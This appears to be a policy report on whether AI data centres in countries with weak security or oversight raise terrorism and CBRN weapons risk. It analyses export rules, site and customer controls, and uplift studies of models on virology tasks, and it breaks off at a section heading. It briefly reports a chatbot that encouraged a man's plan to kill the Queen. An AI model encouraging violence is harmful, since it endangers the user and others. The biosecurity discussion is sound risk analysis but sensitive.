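# AI computing power in countries with weak security and oversight: the risk of terrorism and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse

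## The claim, and the background needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train and run their most capable systems in data centres that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most of those chips are in the United States, but companies are also building large sites in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and elsewhere, and people disagree about how well some of the host countries can guard the sites or know who uses them. Some fear that terrorists or other malicious actors could use this computing power, or the AI models stored at the same sites, to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. US officials cited that fear when they rewrote the export rules for AI chips in October 2024 and January 2025.

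### Chips, models and weapons

An AI chip is a processor designed to do many calculations at once. Compute is the processing power that such chips supply, and a cluster is a large number of them networked to work on one task. Because chips differ, researchers count them in H100-equivalents, one unit being the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the research group Epoch AI put the leading data centres of mid-2024 at about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The largest on Epoch AI's more recent list, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has nearly 1.5 million.

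A model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of mathematical operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on AI chips, described how models are made in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Developers write the model's structure in code, feed it large quantities of data, and let an algorithm adjust its internal numbers, called the model weights, until the outputs improve. This process is called training, and the outputs mean almost nothing before it. Once a model is trained, its weights hold most of what is worth stealing, because the code around them is often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, and whoever copies the weights can run the model. A model whose developer publishes the weights for anyone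 to download is called an open-weight model.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller, more specialised set of data, to give it a skill or change how it behaves. Inference means running the model to answer queries. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) takes a very large cluster, while fine-tuning or running an existing model takes much less computing power. This difference matters because a terrorist group that only wants answers from a model needs only inference.

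Chemical weapons poison people, biological weapons spread disease or toxins, radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and nuclear weapons release energy by fission or fusion. US officials often call roughly the same set "weapons of mass destruction". The obstacles facing an attacker vary a lot across the four types. Lack of knowledge is a bigger obstacle for some than for others, and no AI model can supply the fissile material that a nuclear weapon needs. So a general claim about "CBRN" weapons may well be right about one type and wrong about another.

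### Where the clusters are going, and why

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries, but world capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

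The best-known foreign project is in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5-gigawatt campus, the largest outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 would build it, American companies would help operate it, and the big US cloud companies and other approved providers would get the compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that 5 gigawatts is more than London draws on average, and *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) puts it at about a quarter of the UAE's present electricity demand. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the country in March 2026, and planners have since begun to redraw the project as a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to Reuters reporting relayed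 in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

Malaysia is the main case in Southeast Asia. Over half of the data centre capacity under construction in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, the Philippines and Vietnam combined is in Malaysia, according to industry figures in Malay Mail (2026). *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* (Lee, 2026) names Microsoft and Google as the companies driving the next wave of expansion. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* estimates that one site in the southern state of Johor, DayOne Nusajaya, had about 282,000 H100-equivalents and had cost $9.1 billion by April 2026. Two years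 earlier, that capacity would have made it the largest AI data centre in the world by a wide margin.

Much of the rest has been announced but not built. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of large announced projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Few people would say Canada or South Korea has weak security and oversight. Computing power located abroad is not necessarily badly guarded, though it is easy to confuse the two in arguments about overseas compute.

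Developers seem to build in these countries more for speed than for cheap energy, which is the usual explanation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. For a US site worth roughly $10 billion over its life, a one-year delay costs about $550 million, while doubling the electricity price costs $441 million and losing typical state tax breaks costs $338 million. They estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the UAE and 24 in the United States, without allowing for the war with Iran. The gap is small, and they stress how uncertain each figure is. Still, an Emirati official can direct a state-owned utility to put AI sites first, while an American developer has to deal with several utilities, regulators, landowners and local governments. A construction manager quoted in Malay Mail attributes Malaysia's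 advantage to standard permits and predictable allocation of power and water.

Capital also attracts AI developers to the Gulf. Several leading developers depend on private money, and Gulf sovereign wealth funds have it, as the think tank Brookings notes in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Developers also have reason to run models near their users, because distance slows replies. This applies to inference and much less to training, which can happen almost anywhere.

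### The claim in four premises

Put loosely, the claim is that powerful chips in badly guarded places help terrorists to get terrible weapons. It sounds like a single thought, but it has four parts:

1. AI can lower the barriers to CBRN weapons.
2. The dangerous uses need compute or models that malicious actors cannot otherwise get.
3. Placing compute in a country with weak security or oversight gives those actors access they would not have elsewhere.
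4. Other safeguards do not close the gap.

If all four hold, placing compute in such a country raises the risk of CBRN misuse. That conclusion doesn't follow if any of them fails.

If the first is false, and a model tells a would-be attacker nothing that textbooks and a web search would not, then controlling an entire cluster would not give a group a better weapon. If AI does help, but an open-weight model on a few rented or second-hand machines helps just as much as any cluster in Abu Dhabi, then the danger is real but guarding the Abu Dhabi clusters does not reduce it.

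The third premise is a comparison between places. If the data centre were not built in Johor, the same chips would probably be installed somewhere else, and a customer with a false name and a working payment card might get access there too, so what matters is how much the risk differs between the two places. There are three routes to access. An attacker could rent the chips from anywhere because, as the researcher Lennart Heim said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, "you can dial in remotely". An attacker could also steal the weights of a model stored at the site. Finally, the chips or the whole facility could pass into other hands. Weak oversight of customers matters most for renting, weak security for the theft of weights, and the host government's conduct for a change of control, so a country might do well on one and badly on another.

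The fourth premise is needed because someone who gains access still faces other barriers to carrying out an attack. A compute provider may notice what a customer is doing, a model's safeguards may block the request, a supplier may decline to ship a dangerous material, and the police may already be watching. If those barriers stop nearly everyone who gets past the data centre's defences, weak defences there add little to the risk.

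The conclusion needs all four premises, so doubts about them compound. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all four together about a 24% chance (0.7⁴). These numbers are only illustrative, and even a 24% chance that a policy makes mass-casualty attacks more likely would be high enough to act on. But the compounding is a reason to be wary of anyone who argues hard for the first premise and assumes the other three.

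The premises also have to be true of the same actor, the same weapon and the same route. AI might help amateurs with some chemical or biological task, and only a huge cluster might be able to train the next frontier model, even if no amateur could use such a cluster to train one.

### How the US government stated the worry

BIS set out its reasons twice in under four months. It first did so in an October 2024 rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), which let pre-approved data centres abroad receive AI chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In the background to the rule, BIS wrote that advanced models, trained on advanced chips, could spread dangerous capabilities by lowering the barrier to developing cyberweapons or CBRN weapons. It gave this concern only one sentence before discussing military planning, electronic warfare and mass surveillance, and its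 example of an adversary was China. But the conditions for approval fit the CBRN concern reasonably well. Applicants had to list their current and potential customers and accept on-site reviews by US officials, and BIS would weigh whether the host government had given assurances about safe and secure use.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 has a much fuller argument. BIS began with non-experts, citing a February 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, that AI could make it easier for people without expertise to develop weapons of mass destruction. It also cited an April 2024 report by the Department of Homeland Security that extended the point to "both state and non-state actors". BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that could guide non-experts through making a weapon cheaply.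 These are agency judgements, and BIS offered no case in which this had happened. They also date from early 2024 and concern models far weaker than those of late 2026.

BIS held that every export of an advanced model, or of the chips needed to make one, adds to the chance that it will be stolen or diverted to users the exporting government did not approve, even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. BIS thought the risk varied by destination and was probably greatest for the largest and newest models. It was more concerned about model weights than chips, because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere immediately.

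BIS concluded that the large clusters needed to train frontier models should go only where the risks of diversion or misuse are comparatively low. It listed 18 such places besides the United States, including Japan, Germany, Canada and Taiwan, but not the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Malaysia. A place qualified if its government had measures to prevent diversion and if firms there were likely to use AI in ways that served the common security interests of the United States and its allies. The rule probably comes closest to the claim about terrorists and data centres where BIS writes that limiting the destinations of large quantities of chips could reduce the risk that "malicious state and non-state actors" would gain access to advanced models.

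BIS's argument supports the four premises unevenly. BIS asserted the first with some support, and the third for every foreign country, on a sliding scale. The argument seems weakest on the second, because someone who needs AI to make up for a lack of expertise is very unlikely to train a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips. Someone else would have to train the model, and it would then have to reach the non-expert through theft, a leak, a careless provider or a state that hands it over. BIS did consider theft, and the rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. But it did not cover open-weight models or ordinary access to models over the internet, which a non-expert would presumably try first. On the fourth premise, BIS made the more modest argument that slower diffusion would allow time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before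 the weights and the largest clusters spread around the world.

In the same pages, BIS also gave reasons to allow clusters abroad. It wrote that the world would miss much of the economic and social benefit of AI unless vetted foreign companies could get chips in quantity, and that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in 2025, as the think tank CSIS notes in *If Compute is the New Oil*, but it attached security and reporting conditions when it later approved chips for G42 and Humain.

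### A debate mostly about China

Even in the Diffusion Rule, the concrete example of diversion is Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. When BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, weapons of mass destruction were already among its reasons, but BIS feared then that the Chinese state would use the chips for calculations in weapons design and testing. Heavy computation by a government that already has nuclear weapons is a different problem from an amateur with a chatbot, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

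Outside government, the emphasis is much the same. CSIS describes the diversion risk in the Gulf as the risk that chips will reach China. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, introduces the UAE and Saudi deals as a contest between American and Chinese influence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the Gulf because of its governments' ties to Beijing, their interest in surveillance, and the chance of war. Brookings mentions "nonstate actors" once, in a list of those who might target an overseas site, then singles out China among the rivals who could gain. It does not discuss CBRN weapons.

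This emphasis is reasonable because China has the money, the engineers and an obvious use for the chips. But it means that the terrorism claim relies on evidence about China. Chip smuggling into China shows that buyers with ample money, front companies and a large domestic market can get around export controls. Far fewer people have studied whether a small clandestine group could do the same, or whether it would even want a rack of AI chips.

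## What makes a country's security or oversight weak

"Weak security and oversight" can mean any of five problems: lax customs controls, computing providers that ask customers few questions, badly protected sites, a host government with worrying aims, or political instability. It matters which one a critic has in mind, because a company that wants to ship AI chips on to China needs a host country with lax customs controls, while a terrorist who wants to rent chips needs only a provider that asks few questions.

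### Five kinds of weakness

Site protection means the guards, staff vetting, network defences and other measures that keep outsiders and dishonest insiders away from the machines and the data on them. It depends on the building at least as much as on the country. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) describe "colocation", where several companies rent racks in one building and short-term contractors constantly swap servers. They say colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres and about a fifth of world computing capacity, and warn that a tenant or technician with regular access could tamper with a neighbour's equipment. They also say tampering is much easier overseas, but offer no evidence for this. The natural way to assess site protection is to inspect each site against a published standard. The October 2024 BIS programme for pre-approved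 data centres works roughly this way, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* lists high standards of physical and cyber security among the programme's aims.

A provider knows its customers if it can identify who rents its chips and who owns those customers. An assessor could check whether national law requires providers to verify identities and keep records, then have auditors test whether the checks work. There is a public index of this kind for export controls, but there seems to be none for customer checks.

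*The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) can help in judging a country's control over re-export, meaning its ability to notice and stop chips that leave without permission. It scored 200 countries and territories on 104 indicators of how well they control trade in sensitive goods. The average score was 579 out of 1,300, and the highest was 1,083. Only 76 countries had export laws that Albright and colleagues considered comprehensive enough. Countries earned 63% of the available points for legislation but only 42% for enforcement, so a good law is limited evidence of good control. The index covers nuclear and military goods, and its data come from 2022 and 2023, but chips pass through the same customs offices, so it is probably a fair first guide. A more direct test would compare the number of chips that arrived, according to shipping records, with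 the number an inspector can find.

A fourth factor is the host government's powers and aims. Its powers are fairly easy to check by reading the law, which sets out when officials may compel an operator to hand over data or grant access, and whether a court must agree. Western governments can have broad powers too. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the United States and China both have laws that can oblige their companies to hand over data held anywhere in the world.

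A government's aims are much harder to measure. CSIS raises the possibility that governments will use chips approved for civilian purposes for military programmes or authoritarian control. However, Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing* quotes Steven A. Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations, who calls AI "the mother of all insurance policies" because Gulf rulers hope Washington will protect countries its AI companies depend on. A government with that hope has a strong reason to keep terrorists away from the chips.

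Political stability is the chance that whoever guards the site today will still control it in a few years. The Cato Institute's *2022 Arms Sales Risk Index*, which estimates the risks of selling American weapons abroad, takes its measure of instability from the Fragile States Index. It takes its measure of corruption from Transparency International's ranking of 180 countries, on the grounds that corruption makes theft and unauthorised sale more likely. Both measures could be used for AI chips, with some caution, because a rack of stolen chips, unlike a stolen rifle, needs power, cooling and people who can run it. Corruption belongs under all five headings, since guards, customs officers and ministers can all be bribed.

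### The operator and the work

Even a precise judgement about a country is of limited use for assessing a particular site there, because the operator may be foreign. Richardson and colleagues collected data on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. Using investment value as a rough stand-in for compute, they found that American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total value. They could confirm a domestic operator for only 11% of the value and could not identify any operator for 36%, partly because planned projects often have not announced one.

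A site with a foreign operator can be subject to both the host government, because the building is on its territory, and the operator's home government, because the company is its national. Richardson and colleagues combined their 48% figure with an industry estimate that 54% of world computing capacity is in the United States, and concluded that the US government may have a legal claim over roughly 76% of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). Actual control would also depend on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements with the host. The researchers' data end in 2024, before the largest Gulf projects.

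Security and oversight can differ between sites in the same country, depending on who runs them. An American cloud company's site probably follows the parent's security practices and has to obey American law, though the host government could still seize the building. A state-owned company may have more guards and money, but the government both owns and supervises it, so officials who wanted access would meet little resistance. A small local reseller, which rents capacity in someone else's building and sells it by the hour, might have a handful of staff and little reason to turn away a paying customer.

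The reseller looks like the easiest of the three for a terrorist group to approach, and outsiders know least about it because a survey of large projects will usually miss it. US rules have begun to take account of operators. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), when BIS added licence requirements for chips going to five more countries in November 2026, it exempted qualifying companies with American headquarters. That exemption makes sense as a way to address diversion to China, but it does less about anonymous customers, since American companies have no general duty to identify their customers.

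The work a site does also matters. In its August 2026 paper, Brookings distinguishes training, inference for research (running models inside the company to develop better ones) and inference that serves users. It treats the first two as more sensitive because a site that develops frontier models concentrates so much value in one place. Such a site may hold weights that the developer has never released, but it has few outside customers, so the main worry is theft. A site that serves users also needs a copy of the weights, but its users can usually reach the same model from anywhere, so moving the servers from Virginia to Abu Dhabi hardly changes who can use it.

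These categories fit companies like OpenAI and Google better than they fit the terrorism claim. They leave out providers that rent bare chips to customers who bring their own models, and not knowing who the customer is matters most for these providers.

Brookings sets out four risks of building abroad:

- theft, sabotage or covert access
- the host's legal powers
- dependence on the host
- physical attack

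The August paper argues that how serious each item on its list is depends on the workload, the operator and the host's strategic alignment with the United States, so it is more useful to ask which work can go where, and on what conditions, than whether a country is "safe". But the paper only sets the agenda for nine months of research and does not yet rate any country. Its list also reflects American strategic interests. Dependence, for example, gives a host government leverage over Washington, which is a real disadvantage for the United States but does not help anyone make a weapon. The list omits unidentified customers.

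### Capable states with disputed oversight

A country can be called "weak" because of doubts about oversight alone. The UAE is a rich and tightly run state that can buy as much site security as anyone, but its critics doubt whether outsiders can check what its companies do. The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (2026) notes that G42 publicly renounced its past links with China and the Chinese technology sector, and argues that only independent verification of the company's operations, ownership and partnerships can settle the matter. That seems right, since a public promise is hard to verify. But this suspicion is about China, and the UAE's record on terrorism counts in its favor. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS credits the country with decades of work alongside the United States against Iran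 and allied groups such as Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis.

Singapore and Malaysia have working courts, police and ministries, but still have a problem with chips being diverted. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, reports an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Singaporean government replied that the country rests on "a strong rule of law". Both the allegation and the government's reply could be true, because officials in a country with honest courts may still not know what is inside a server rack.

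Malaysia is in a similar position, and its weakness is in re-export control. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the government has told data centres to comply with American chip rules. The government also knows that it has approved 117 projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). But in mid-November officials were still trying to find out whether chips that had entered the country had left.

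In Bahrain, the threat came from outside the country. According to Brookings, Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards chose the Amazon site there, one of three facilities damaged in March 2026, for its role in American military and intelligence operations. Having an American operator lowers some risks but seems to have raised this one. A stable, well-run country can still be within range of foreign drones, which an index of fragile states would probably not capture. The case matters less for the CBRN claim than the headlines suggest, because a strike takes compute out of use and helps a terrorist only if somebody can then get at the damaged site.

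### Where terrorists are and where the chips are

Failed states have armed groups but almost no AI chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions (groups of data centres that sell computing to the public) in only 39 countries. Thirty of these offered graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call the places without any a "compute desert". The count leaves out private clusters, but a country like Somalia is unlikely to have large ones. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) puts over 90% of leading firms' projected AI compute in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, and lists the quality of institutions among the factors that attract companies to a location. Companies therefore already avoid many of the worst hosts,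 because they don't want to put billions of dollars of equipment where the power fails and militias collect the taxes.

Some countries fall in between. Pakistan, Nigeria and Kenya have all suffered repeated jihadist attacks, and each has more than ten projects in the data that Richardson and colleagues collected. However, setbacks were reported at 30% of the projects in Pakistan, 21% in Nigeria and 16% in Kenya, and the data centres may not all be AI clusters. India has much larger plans and a long history of terrorist attacks. Terrorists and large compute certainly coincide if "presence" means that terrorists have struck on a country's soil, as they have in the United States. But there seems to be no case yet of a country with both large compute and an armed group strong enough to overrun a major AI site.

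Customers can rent computing power from anywhere, so it hardly matters whether weak security and weak oversight occur in the same country. The concern is a provider that doesn't know its customers, whichever country it is in. Shah and Feldman say that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to make American cloud providers verify who uses their servers to train AI models is effectively dead, and that data centre landlords rarely publicise who their other tenants are. Since most AI compute is in the United States, lax customer checks there could well give hidden customers access to more chips than lax checks in Malaysia do. American police can at least get a warrant for the providers' records, which helps if the records are accurate.

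### The BIS Country Groups

BIS's Country Groups are the closest thing to an official measure of a country's security and oversight. Exporters mainly use them to check whether they can ship an item without applying for a licence, as Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR* explains.

| Group | What it contains |
|---|---|
| A | Partners in export control. A:1 to A:4 largely follow membership of four international control regimes; A:5 and A:6 bring further privileges, with A:5 for close partners |
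| B | Most of the world, which gets a basic level of trust |
| D | Countries of concern: national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3), missiles (D:4), US arms embargo (D:5) |
| E | Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, for support of terrorism or under a US embargo |

A country can be in several groups. According to Morrison Foerster's account of the November 2026 rule, the licence requirement for AI chips applies to countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus the five countries that BIS added by name. Being in D:3 does not trigger the requirement, although that group seems the most relevant here.

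The lists also give odd results when read as a ranking of security. The D lists mostly concern what a state might build or pass on, and they were never meant to measure whether it can guard a server hall. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, which sets out the groups, puts Taiwan and Israel in both A and D, yet BIS trusted Taiwan with the largest AI clusters in January 2025. Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger and Nigeria, which are all fighting jihadist insurgencies, are in Group B and in no part of Group D.

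Foreign policy clearly affects which group a country is put in. D:5 follows the State Department's list of arms embargoes. BIS (2019) took Venezuela out of Group B and put it on the national security, nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile lists in a single rule. All four dangers are unlikely to have grown at the same moment, and Washington was then trying to force Nicolás Maduro from power. When BIS moved the UAE from D:3 and D:4 to A:5 in July 2026, it cited military and commercial ties as well as better trade controls. Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) calls the earlier listing a "mixed signal" because it treated a close security partner as a serious diversion risk. BIS also had to name Malaysia and Singapore separately in November because neither was in a D group, so the groups did not cover the problem that worried it.

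The groups contain information about weapons proliferation and membership of control regimes, but they are a poor guide to whether a terrorist could misuse a data centre. A note to the same supplement mentions the Treasury Department's ban on dealings with designated terrorists, which fits better because it targets the person instead of the country. But a provider can only obey that ban if it knows who its customers are.

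### Whether "weak" just means "not Western"

Some people object that "weak" is a label that Western governments put on states they distrust. The record of the Country Groups partly supports this objection. The Middle East Institute's *Why US Should Build Data Centers Dubai and Riyadh* warns Washington against turning away willing Gulf partners out of suspicion, or because it divides the world into democracies and autocracies. Even using one of the more careful measures, Albright and colleagues found that northern countries generally outscored southern ones, and developed countries outscored developing ones. This may be because customs laboratories and trained prosecutors cost money, and it may also be partly because the countries that wrote the rules find it easier to score well on them.

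Stating the criteria for weak security or oversight, rather than just labelling a country weak, shows its government what it can dispute or fix. Several governments contacted Albright and colleagues to supply information or ask how to improve, and the average score rose by 33 points from the 2021 edition. Stated criteria also apply to everyone, including the United States, which would do badly on customer checks. A well-run site in Abu Dhabi could score higher than a careless one in Ohio.

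The objection is strongest against the criterion of "strategic alignment". Brookings has good reason to include it, since an unfriendly host could do the United States serious harm. But alignment describes a relationship with Washington, and a host cannot improve it through better physical security or record-keeping. It is also a poor predictor of the risks this report covers. China is in D:5 and far from aligned with the United States, yet its government has strong reason to keep a terrorist group away from its clusters.

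## What AI adds to a terrorist's ability to make CBRN weapons

The first premise is that AI can lower the barriers to CBRN weapons. Researchers call this effect "uplift", meaning how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with other available tools, usually a web search. A model can contain a lot of information about viruses and still give little uplift if a lack of information was not the main obstacle.

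### The obstacle differs by weapon

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes an industrial plant that even determined governments have found slow to build and hard to hide. A terrorist group would have to steal or buy the material, which a chatbot cannot supply.

The difficulty of getting radioactive material also limits radiological weapons, though less severely, because hospitals and factories use strong radioactive sources. In 1995 Chechen separatists left a package of radioactive caesium in a Moscow park and told journalists where to find it. The hard part was getting the caesium, and a language model would have helped little with that.

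Many of the ingredients for chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses, but making a nerve agent in quantity, and storing it without poisoning the people who made it, takes considerable skill. Know-how probably matters most for biological weapons. Organisms reproduce, so a small starting amount can be enough, and much of the equipment is standard in research laboratories. A contagious agent could also kill people far from the release site, which is why most research on AI and CBRN weapons is about biology, much of it about viruses.

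AI companies have also narrowed their own thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. The two thresholds it applies in 2026 cover only chemical and biological weapons.

### From intent to delivery

An attack passes through five stages (intent, planning, acquisition, production and delivery), and failure at any one of them can end it.

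AI can affect a person's intent to commit violence. In December 2021 a man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot companion that had encouraged the idea. But there is no particular reason to expect this effect to push people towards CBRN weapons rather than other weapons.

Planning is where current models seem most useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for its September models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes tests in which experts tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help. Reviewers called it very strong at choosing scenarios and working out logistics. (Fable and Mythos are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted customers.)

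During acquisition, a model can explain what a project requires, but a supplier still decides whether to fill the order. During production, it can suggest why an experiment failed, which a beginner would otherwise have to learn from an experienced colleague, but it can't do the laboratory work. A model could also help with some of the planning for delivery, though it doesn't control the equipment or conditions involved.

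### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, land, science graduates and the legal protection Japan gave religious groups, but it still found chemical and biological weapons very difficult to produce. *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011) is probably the fullest account, and draws on interviews that Richard Danzig and colleagues held with former members.

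The sect's biological programme failed. Between 1990 and 1995 its members sprayed what they believed to be botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Scientists later examined a sample from 1993 and found a harmless anthrax strain used in animal vaccines.

Its chemists did better, making small amounts of the nerve agent sarin, which the sect used to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. But the factory they built to produce sarin in bulk never worked as planned and injured some of the people inside. For the attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, they used a hurried, impure batch. It killed 13 people and sent thousands to hospital, far less harm than the sect had aimed for.

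A good AI model might well have caught some of Aum's scientific errors, but it is much less clear that it would have prevented the accidents or solved the problems caused by secrecy among members and a leader who wanted results before his staff could deliver them. Current models also have a weakness that would have hurt Aum. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans and understated obstacles until someone challenged it, and that users who didn't know enough to challenge it tended to carry its errors into their own work.

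### What models know

The best-known measure of relevant knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. It has 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the true ones and no false ones, so a low score does not necessarily mean little knowledge. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the study, scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts.

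Newer models score even higher. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that helped create the test, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, scored about 61%. Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1. Progress has been slower lately. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test but lower on two other biology tests.

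Models from companies with weaker safeguards also have this knowledge. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model called Beam and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 52% on the text-only questions, compared with 21.1% for experts. On a companion test about human pathogens, all 13 models in the comparison beat the expert score of 31%.

These numbers come from written questions that experts composed in technical language. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether such tests capture what an amateur would need to develop a bioweapon. They may not, because an amateur may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer, and would still have to carry out the instructions even if the answer were perfect.

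### What people can do with them

Studies with human participants address the first doubt fairly directly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten of the novices came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Those with access to models were roughly four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, similarly reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus.

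The largest test of the second doubt, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave a very different result. In it, 153 people recruited in the Boston area, with almost no laboratory experience, worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received training only in safety and general AI use, and had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

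The tasks used harmless materials but resembled the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but the difference just missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because videos show how to do the physical work. The models often gave wrong answers when participants needed specific DNA sequences or reagents.

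This result does not rule out uplift from AI. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they added afterwards, their best estimate was that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

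So a modest benefit is likely and a very large one unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models. The trial probably understates the danger in some ways, because the models are now out of date, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and a determined attacker might work for longer than the trial's eight weeks. It also overstates the danger, because participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one working process and were given a fully equipped laboratory, which a terrorist would have to set up without attracting attention.

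AI developers have also run trials, mostly of written work rather than lab work. To test Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic asked small groups to draft plans for acquiring a bioweapon. Groups with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with the model scored 63%. In 2026 it tested how well people could write a virology protocol with its Mythos Preview model. *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures per attempt with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The newest model, Mythos Preview, did best, but Opus 4.6 did worse than the model it replaced, which suggests that small differences in such trials don't mean much.

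Expert ratings are even noisier. In the Mythos 5.1 tests, two chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero out of four, the score for help no better than a textbook. The biologists' median score was two, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. No expert gave it a four, the score for rare insight from a world leader in the field. Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to design an agent that could cause mass harm, and reviewers found their plans only marginally feasible.

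### Why the developers tightened their safeguards

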